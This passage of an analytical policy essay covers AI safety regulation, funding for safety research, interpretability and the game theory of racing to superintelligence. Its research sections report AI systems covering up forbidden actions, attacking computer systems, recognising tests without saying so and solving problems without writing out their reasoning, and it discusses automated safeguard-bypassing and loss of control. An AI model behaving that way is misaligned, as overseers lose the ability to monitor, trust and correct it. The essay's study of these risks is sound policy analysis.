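| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | Commission can evaluate models | Promised |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None | Commission can restrict a model | None |
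| Legal force | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the measures in it or had promised to. A chief executive's public promise still has some value, because customers, investors and employees can complain if the company breaks it. But the accord does little to reduce the incentive to cut corners on safety, since a company that does so keeps the money it saves.

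Even those involved disagree about what the accord achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump talked of a board of about ten people to oversee the industry. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October Trump put Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others.

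### Why the administration prefers promises to law

Trump's main reasons are economic growth and the contest with China. On the day of the accord he promised never to "stifle" a technology that he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said the United States was "leading by a lot" in a race with no second place. He also thinks the companies understand that they have to police themselves. The effect of safety rules on American competitiveness is a separate and disputed question, but Trump's claim about the lead does not help his argument much, because a country far ahead can accept more delay than one that is nearly level.

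The administration also doubts that the danger is as great as critics claim. In September Trump called recent concerns about AI a "hoax" and attempts to limit the technology a conspiracy (Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026)). Vice President JD Vance compared the excitement over AI and attempts to regulate it with governments' response to COVID-19, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that Vance rejected fears of AI seizing nuclear weapons but warned that frontier models already pose significant cybersecurity risks.

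Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw merit in light regulation and told Rugaber and colleagues that companies need room to innovate in safety as well as in ability. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on companies to police themselves, and pointed out that hacking incidents will do more damage as models improve. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

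The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing development would be good. In 2025, some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political fund, came from people who run or invest in AI companies, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife. This gives the public a reason to want commitments that do not depend on the signatories' goodwill, though the donations do not prove that the companies bought a lenient policy.

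Vance also objects that regulation may protect the companies that ask for it. In September he said he felt "a little bit weird" about leading AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse" (IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026)). He did not name any companies or explain what they hoped to gain, but the usual worry is that compliance costs a small company about as much as a large one. A programme of audits and paperwork costing $5 million a year would take 0.025 percent of revenue from a company with sales of $20 billion, but 10 percent from a start-up with sales of $50 million.

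Legislators have partly answered this objection with revenue thresholds like those in California and New York, which exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties. The objection is more serious for licensing. Anthropic's proposal sets its threshold by computing power, so a new company that trained a very large model would need approval before the model had earned any revenue. An approval system also gives established companies, which know the officials and can afford lawyers, more chances to influence the outcome.

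Voluntary arrangements can favour large companies too. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to agree on a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the framework private, which upset smaller developers. Under the agreement, the signatories will develop safety standards among themselves. A law at least has to be public, and smaller companies can lobby against it while a legislature is considering it.

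The industry does not always welcome oversight either. A draft executive order in May would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry figures, including Sacks, and then signed a version in June with a 30-day review. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that participation is voluntary. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, called the order a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases.

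Vance has not ruled out legislation. He wants to "regulate smartly" and would prefer Congress and the White House to agree on any system of rules so that it lasts. For now, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, he has chosen to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### The resilience objection

Other critics think the argument about developers gives too little weight to everyone else. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and that models will keep improving quickly. But they expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. They want institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

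Resilience is a society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents and to recover from them. For example, hospitals need to keep working when their computers fail, and software companies need to repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them. These defences work whether a dangerous model comes from California or China, and whether it was released, was stolen or escaped its developer's control. National safety rules cannot offer such broad protection, especially against foreign open-weight models. Resilience also does not require regulators to identify dangerous models in advance.

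The weakness of resilience is that it depends on action by thousands of hospitals, banks, water companies and public offices, while a safety law has to change the behaviour of only a handful of companies. If organisations change as slowly as Kapoor and his colleagues expect, they will also be slow to improve their defences, and an attacker with a new model does not have to wait for them. Better defences might contain an accident like July's, but they would be less reliable against systems much more capable than the people defending against them. That matters more if such systems arrive soon, which the three researchers do not assume.

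Rules can also make society more resilient. Hospitals and banks can learn from incident reports what to prepare for, and a compulsory delay before a model's release could give defenders a head start. If the model were unusually good at finding flaws in software, for instance, software companies could use it for a few weeks to repair their products before attackers got access.

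## The case for putting safety research first

Safety rules can make developers take more care, and a national lead can give them more time, but neither provides a method for making a powerful AI system safe. People who put research first think such methods are what the world lacks most. A law might forbid companies to release a model until they had shown that people could always correct it or switch it off. Without an agreed test, officials would have to block every advanced model or accept weak evidence. Similarly, a country with an eight-month lead could pause for six months, but its researchers would learn little if they did not know which experiments to run.

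Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's announcement of the Alignment Project. He thinks progress on alignment is too slow compared with the development of AI.

Safety findings also spread between countries more easily than laws do. If an American team publishes a way to detect deception in AI models, a Chinese developer can use it, and Americans benefit because an accident in China could harm them too. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The researchers released the code and trained versions for popular open models.

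A rival may ignore a safety method that is expensive to use. Part of the research agenda is therefore to reduce this expense, known as the safety tax, so that developers adopt safe methods even where no law requires them to. In some formal models, however, developers respond to better safety methods by racing faster, which would cancel part of the benefit.

### Why companies underfund it

Published safety research is what economists call a public good, because many people can use it without using it up and it is hard to exclude those who have not paid. For example, a project might cost $60 million and save each of five developers $20 million in expected losses, and everyone else a combined $500 million. The total benefit would be ten times the cost, but no single company would gain enough to pay for the project alone. All five would gain by splitting the cost, but each would gain more if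 the other four paid.

A company can keep its safety findings secret, but then its competitors' systems become no safer. Companies do have some commercial reasons to do safety research. The UK government describes lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, so a developer that makes its models more reliable can expect more customers. That encourages work on faults that customers notice, but companies have less reason to study dangers that may appear only in much more capable systems, or that would mainly hurt people who are not their customers.

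### What governments can do

The simplest remedy is to give researchers grants. The Alignment Project offers them up to £1 million each, according to AISI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the project started with £15 million, a week after the White House called for similar funding. Its funding has since grown to more than £27 million.

Outside researchers also need computing power, because few universities can afford to run experiments on large models. The Alignment Project includes up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the technology news site DIGIT. But credits do not give researchers access to the inner workings of the best commercial models, so outside researchers mostly have to study open-weight ones.

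A public institute can test models before release and keep what it learns confidential where necessary. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests new models, does research and develops technical standards. The same package, set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits let the laboratory do more with its public money, but they also make it depend on companies that other parts of government have to assess.

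Governments could also require companies to do more safety research themselves, for instance by setting a minimum share of computing power for it. But it is hard to define what counts as safety research, and a company could meet the target by relabeling reliability work it would have done anyway. A levy on developers to fund outside research would avoid this problem, because the government would choose the projects, but it would make less use of the people who know the most advanced models best.

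### Subsidies and the price of chips

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, used an early mathematical model and found that lowering the price of computing power to encourage safety research can make a disaster more likely. A developer can use the same chips for safety or for performance, and competition may push it towards performance.

In the model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between the two. Its chance of winning the race equals its share of the competitors' combined performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which costs everyone. Two equations describe what the computing power produces:

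- performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β
- safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × (performance)^−θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. A and B measure how efficiently the developer works, while α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with more computing power. θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable, so a high θ means a high safety tax.

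If the developers are identical, higher chip prices improve safety when θ is greater than α/β, and lower prices improve it when θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a fall in prices leads a developer to double its computing power for both purposes. Its odds of avoiding a disaster then fall by about 29 percent if θ is 2, but rise by about 19 percent if θ is 0.5. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so a government that made chips cheaper for everyone would not know whether it was improving safety.

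A government could instead subsidise a single developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because competitors can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk. The result also depends on the prize having a fixed size. Real companies earn more from a better AI system even without close competitors, so a dominant company might keep using its cheap chips to improve performance.

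It is also hard to know which developer to help. When the safety tax is high, subsidizing the more productive developer is better than subsidizing its weaker competitor, because narrowing the gap encourages both to cut corners. Helping the developer that is more afraid of a disaster can also backfire. Its less cautious competitor may fall behind and sacrifice safety to catch up, which the cautious one would have been slower to do in the same position. Jensen and colleagues found a dependable benefit from helping the cautious developer only when it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its competitor does and no one but the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

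These results come from solving the model on a computer for many sets of assumptions, so they are regular patterns rather than proofs. A bigger limitation is that the model assumes one developer's safety research never helps another make its systems safer. That leaves out shared knowledge, the main reason for public funding. The model is a good argument against giving developers cheap chips and hoping that they will be safe, but a weak one against paying for research that everyone can use.

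### How much goes to safety now

No complete count exists of the people or money devoted to safety research, and the partial counts use different definitions. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the organisations in the field and estimates the full-time staff at each. The total is about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, up from 400 altogether in 2022. This method misses people who spend only part of their time on safety, so it may undercount safety workers at large companies.

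The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that investment in safety jobs looked like a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. According to a summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 were at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. The percentage compares safety staff with the whole workforce, including people who do no research. If a third of the employees were researchers, there would be about a tenth as many safety workers as researchers.

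Spending is harder to trace. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, going by its public grants, far more than the British grant fund. A rough estimate for 2026 is $1 billion. Figures for spending inside the companies are scarce. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which could mean a tenth or a half. Without more precise company figures, nobody can calculate the ratio of capability spending to safety spending.

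The share of accepted papers about AI safety at three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only the two conferences that had already taken place. A language model classified the nearly 56,000 papers by their titles and abstracts, so the categories are rough, and much safety work never goes to a conference. The 2,328 safety papers were also spread unevenly across topics. Interpretability was the subject of 657, monitoring of 53 and control of only nine. Control means preventing a model from doing harm even if it has the wrong goals.

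*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares the companies' published research. OpenAI does better than its reputation suggests and is improving, while much of Google DeepMind's published work is about applications and capabilities. The margins of error overlap or nearly do, so the comparison cannot support a firm ranking.

All these measures suggest that safety is a small but growing part of AI research. They do not show that useful findings would increase in proportion to funding. A field with roughly a thousand full-time workers cannot quickly put unlimited funds to good use, and new researchers take years to train. Governments may get more useful findings at first by helping scientists from neighbouring fields move into safety work.

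### What recent research has delivered

Anthropic's interpretability team is a useful test of what funding for safety research achieves, because it has worked for years on one of the field's most ambitious goals. It mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. This has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

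One reason for the change is that an easier way of supervising models is becoming less dependable. Developers can often catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported a similar decline in the method's dependability between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also needs to explain recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. To do that, it has to find out what was happening inside the model at the time.

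The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, for example, uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a description in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the original activity.

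Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to audit it. In some cases the descriptions indicated that Claude had recognised a test, although it had not said so in its answer. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those with the tool did better than the baselines.

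But the training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a description can sound plausible and be wrong. The researchers had to check their findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Two leading teams have now made full understanding a lower priority, which weakens any plan that depends on achieving it in time. The change also shows that research can produce useful tools before it produces a full theory.

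Some still think the original aim is within reach. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that neural networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons. Their best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames ordinary design problems in the early model they studied. With better designs, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the final layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is far from enough to predict what a whole model will do.

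The disagreement affects what governments should fund. A company dealing with hacking incidents has good reason to prefer research that produces useful results within 18 months. Governments may add most by funding slower work that companies are moving away from.

### Safety work that also improves capabilities

One objection to funding safety research is that some of it speeds up the development of the technology it is supposed to make safe. Training models on human feedback is the standard example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it also helped turn language models into popular commercial products. Interpretability research could have a similar effect if a better understanding of models helps developers train stronger ones.

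Companies readily adopt safety methods that also improve their products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both safe and capable. Where safety and performance go together, θ is low and developers have less reason to skimp on safety. But these methods may also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Funders who worry about this can favour work that adds little to a model's abilities, such as monitoring, security and tests for dangerous behaviour.

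A related objection is that some "safety" research only measures general ability. Ren and colleagues made this case in *Safetywashing* (2024), which compared many models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general capability. More capable models did better on several of the safety tests, so a developer could report progress on safety just by training a stronger model. Other safety tests showed no such pattern. Some showed the reverse, with stronger models containing more information that could help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to focus on goals that can be separated from general progress.

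The properties in those tests still matter. If stronger models give fewer false answers, their users are better off, whatever the cause. But public money should go mainly to problems that companies will not solve while making better products. Grant-makers can check for this by asking whether a method improves safety when the model's general ability stays the same. Experiments come close to this test when they compare investigators who are given a new tool with others who lack it, because any gain is more likely to come from the tool than from a stronger model.

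### Whether research can keep up

The most serious objection is that safety research may be too slow to keep up with AI. Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control these systems. Britain's AI Security Institute has also warned policymakers that model monitoring is advancing too slowly, according to *AI safety*, a news page on AIAIAI.FYI. A grant programme that takes a year to choose its projects and three more to produce results could yield findings about models that nobody uses any more.

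AI can speed up safety research too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example. The company pays outsiders to look for prompts that get past its safeguards, and hundreds of people have taken part. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an in-house method by January 2027 that could match or exceed all of them together at getting past its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders' work on its biological weapons safeguards. By its own assessment, it had met the goal by October 2026.

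If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, safety falls further behind even though both move faster. For example, if capability research becomes three times as fast and safety research twice as fast, a calendar year brings three years' worth of new capabilities but only two years' worth of safety work.

Automation works best where success is easy to check. For example, an AI system can try thousands of prompts against a safeguard and learn from which ones get past it. It is much harder to check whether a model will remain under control in situations that nobody has tested. An AI system researching that question could produce a convincing but mistaken answer, and a misaligned one might do so deliberately. People would still have to check the work, and their time could become the main limit on progress.

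If AI systems did take over much of the research, a shortage of human specialists would matter less, and how developers divided computing power between safety and capability work would matter more. A developer could move thousands of AI systems from capability work to safety in a day, without training anyone. But this would slow it down relative to its competitors, and more safety grants would not prevent that.

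## The case against racing

Competition can push developers to put chips and people into capability research even when they know how to make their systems safer. Opponents of racing see this pressure as the main danger. Many supporters of a national lead agree that a race is risky but think losing it would be worse. Opponents' boldest reply is that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own security.

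Katzke and Futerman (2024) made this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, soon after an official commission on relations with China urged Congress to fund a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The proposed programme was modelled on the Manhattan Project, America's wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind such a race and try to show that those assumptions make the race self-defeating.

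### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

People who want to race assume that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, AI has to improve suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. The new system also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not defenseless. Supporters of a race also assume that governments know all this and act rationally to survive, because otherwise there would be no rival to race against.

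On these assumptions, a race makes war more likely. If an American superintelligence could disarm China, Beijing would have good reason to stop the project before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres or chip factories, hoping that the United States would not answer a limited strike with nuclear weapons. China could also try to shrink the American lead by stealing the research. If that failed, an attack would look more attractive.

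Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this danger. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its project, but it would struggle to conceal the data centres, electricity use and supply chains. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning without an attack. But then the race would have to be close, and the United States would have none of the spare time that Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead to provide.

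A race also makes loss of control more harmful and more likely. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its own country's army. And a country could leave every rival far behind only if its AI improved so fast that researchers had little time to replace control methods that stopped working.

Finally, winning the race could destroy the winner's democracy. The few people in charge of the system, whether in a company or a security agency, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Amodei wants legal limits to prevent this, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that any limits could restrain people with so much power. They also expect a race to produce a hurried, secret project that the public could not scrutinise.

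The paper estimates none of these probabilities, so it shows that racing is dangerous but not that it is more dangerous than the alternatives. The step from racing to war is especially uncertain. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose a race, note that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and that bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres would be an enormous gamble. But they think a government might take that gamble if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, just as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They also point out that AI capability is much harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win.

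### Dangers that remain after winning

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that solving alignment would remove only one of five catastrophic risks, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. Supporters of racing often hope that the leading country can solve alignment, build the most powerful system first and then use it safely, but on this argument, the other four would remain. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power, and a frightened rival could start a war. Rapid change could disrupt one part of society after another until the whole broke down. People could also hand over more decisions to AI because their competitors were doing so, until they lost any real control.

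Dealing with these dangers takes laws, treaties and new institutions, which are harder to speed up than programming. The dangers can also return with each new generation of AI, so being first does not end them.

Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests to detect when a model is becoming too dangerous, and the results are of little use if competition prevents developers from stopping. Racing also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. If it doubles the pace of development, they have half as long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that better models can help with safety research, but they doubt that technical progress alone could settle a dispute between the United States and China.

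Critics of racing also question the value of winning. If AI improves in many small steps, a country might need to be far ahead before it could dominate anyone. In one illustration, the leader might have to reach level 30 while its rival was still at level 15. The leader would struggle to keep this lead if the rival could steal its models or train its own models on their answers.

The doubt about whether being first brings decisive power partly undercuts *The Manhattan Trap*. If being first does not bring such power, winning is worth less, but coming second is also less frightening and a rival has less reason to attack. The more an opponent of racing relies on this doubt, the less weight they can give to the risk of a preventive war.

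### How high the danger has to be

Supporters of racing often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Whether AI fits this model depends on the chance of catastrophe, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If neither races, both score 0. If one country builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, that country scores 20 and the other loses 20. If the builder loses control, both lose 80. A country that races alone always builds it first, and if both race, each is equally likely to build it first.

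When the chance of losing control is 10 percent, a country that races alone has an expected score of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10. The table gives one country's expected score for each combination of choices, and the same scores apply to the other country.

| Chance of losing control | This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Race | 10 | −8 |
| 10 percent | Hold back | 0 | −26 |
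| 30 percent | Race | −10 | −24 |
| 30 percent | Hold back | 0 | −38 |

At 10 percent, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore race and expect to lose 8, although both would get 0 if they both held back. At 30 percent, a country should still race if its rival does, but hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither country gains by breaking it, but mutual racing is also stable.

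The change comes at 20 percent, where the expected gain from racing alone falls to zero. In general, the threshold is W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. The threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

The harm from losing the race does not appear in this formula, because a country can't lose the race if its rival holds back. But it does affect how much the two countries need to trust each other. At a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, holding back is the better choice for a country that is at least 58 percent sure its rival will do the same. If the penalty for losing were 40 points instead of 20, the country would have to be at least 68 percent sure. With the original penalty and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, it would need to be only 25 percent sure. Katzke and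 Futerman similarly think treaties could work even if each side's means of checking on the other were far from perfect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also end with a trust dilemma. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint scores 3, racing alone 4, racing together 2 and holding back alone 0. They cut the score for racing together to 1 because of the dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because the prize is doubtful. That leaves racing alone level with mutual restraint. Mutual restraint scores higher only after their final step, which raises it to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own. They chose the numbers to show the order of the outcomes, so the tables illustrate their argument but are not further evidence for it.

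The case against racing is much stronger if competition itself adds to the danger. Suppose the chance of losing control is 30 percent when one country races alone but 50 percent when both race. Against a racing rival, racing now scores −40, while holding back still scores −38. A selfish country should then hold back whatever its rival does. We would need evidence from outside the game to know whether competition really has so large an effect.

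Katzke and Futerman concede that a government could have selfish reasons to race. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which would end in either Chinese dominance or loss of control. A government that cared only about national survival would consider Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad, so it would choose the 10 percent risk.

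One objection to that conclusion is that extinction is far worse than defeat. When discussing the fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman rely instead on the hope that American restraint would make China less likely to build superintelligence. In their example, restraint would be safer if it brought that chance below 10 percent.

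### Racing against a rival who is not close

In a trust dilemma, a country that wrongly believes its rival is racing will start a race that neither side wanted. The United States has twice overestimated a rival's progress on an important weapon.

The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and Germany never made an effort on the American scale. In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found documents that showed how little the Germans had achieved. The American project continued anyway, and the United States used its bombs against Japan. During the project, spies passed key information to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

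In the late 1950s, American politicians and officials warned of a "missile gap", a coming Soviet lead in intercontinental nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy used the issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated, partly from satellite photographs, that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for these missiles, fewer than the United States had. The United States still built about a thousand of the missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force and overtook the American total by about 1970, though it also had other reasons to build.

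Governments can also underestimate a rival. The Soviet atomic bomb arrived years earlier than American intelligence had expected. In the early 1940s the United States could not reliably tell how little Germany had done, so its decision to start building a bomb was reasonable even though its fear was wrong. Its decision to continue at full speed after better evidence arrived is harder to defend.

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States may be making a similar mistake about China. They see no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which can win lighter regulation from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that researchers still moved between countries and that many leading models were open-weight.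 They warn that a country that acts as if a race has begun might start one.

These signs are good evidence against an all-out Chinese government programme, but they do not show that China is content to stay behind. A developer can release open-weight models to win users while working hard to catch up. China's best developers are only months behind America's, much closer than Germany ever came to the Manhattan Project.

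### From restraint to prohibition

The mildest policy that follows from these arguments is to reject a national crash programme. Katzke and Futerman say the United States could do this and still try to keep a general advantage in technology. Governments could also share their safety findings with rivals. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

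Deterrence is a more dangerous option. Under a 2025 proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, each country would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, with cyberattacks if possible and missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but are unsure whether it would be worth the risk. A false report about a data centre could start a war, and better training methods would eventually let developers use smaller data centres that are harder to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international agreements, ranging from shared safety tests to a joint decision not to build AGI yet.

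The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would go much further. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

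*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued three weeks earlier, proposes penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would use agreements and export controls to prevent its development abroad. The sponsors say in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that they are holding companies to their own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.

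The bill's definitions are a problem. The early summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include much weaker systems than the definition Cappelletti reported. The bill would also ban AI with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has such traits, by the sponsors' own account. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the list of traits could be read to cover many ordinary products.

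Some people who fear advanced AI also oppose the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but he rejects a permanent ban by one country. The game above shows why acting alone is hard to justify. If the chance of catastrophe is the same however many countries race, a country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst score. An American ban would serve American interests only if it led China to hold back too, or if competition raised the chance of catastrophe enough.

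Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans controlled. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, though President Trump could still veto the bill. Reason reports that Casar now has a narrower priority for the new Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement. Campaigners are also seeking bans on superintelligence elsewhere. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the advocacy group ControlAI is working with legislators in several countries.

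### A rival who sees less danger

Restraint is harder to achieve if the two governments disagree about the risk. Suppose that, in the game above, the United States puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent and China puts it at 10 percent. China will then think it should race whatever the United States does, so even perfect proof of American restraint would not change its decision. The United States, expecting this, does better by racing too, because its payoff is −24 if it races and −38 if it holds back.

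This is a gap in *The Manhattan Trap*, which assumes that governments understand the military value of superintelligence. A government can understand this value and still believe its own engineers will keep control. Sharing evidence about dangerous behaviour might bring the two estimates closer. Penalties could also help. China expects to gain 10 points by racing alone, so sanctions that took away more than 10 points would make holding back its best response to American restraint.

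The American government may also be the sceptical one. According to Roll Call, Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A Chinese leader who feared losing control of AI would have reason to doubt that the American government shared that fear.

### Power without superintelligence

The game has a single prize, but countries also gain from AI far less capable than superintelligence. Better tools for cyberattack, intelligence and drone warfare can bring some military advantage, and a country that gave up superintelligence would still want them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count competition for these tools as racing, because it has no finishing line and a country that falls behind can catch up. Their argument therefore does not settle how fast a country should develop such AI.

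Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They expect superintelligence to be easier to single out, since it would need the largest data centres and the economy would not yet depend on it. That distinction is clearest if a government builds superintelligence in a separate project, and much less clear when private companies develop ever more capable models for ordinary customers and use those models to help build the next generation. A country could then come close to superintelligence through commercial competition, without its government deciding to race.

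## The case for slowing development while keeping the lead

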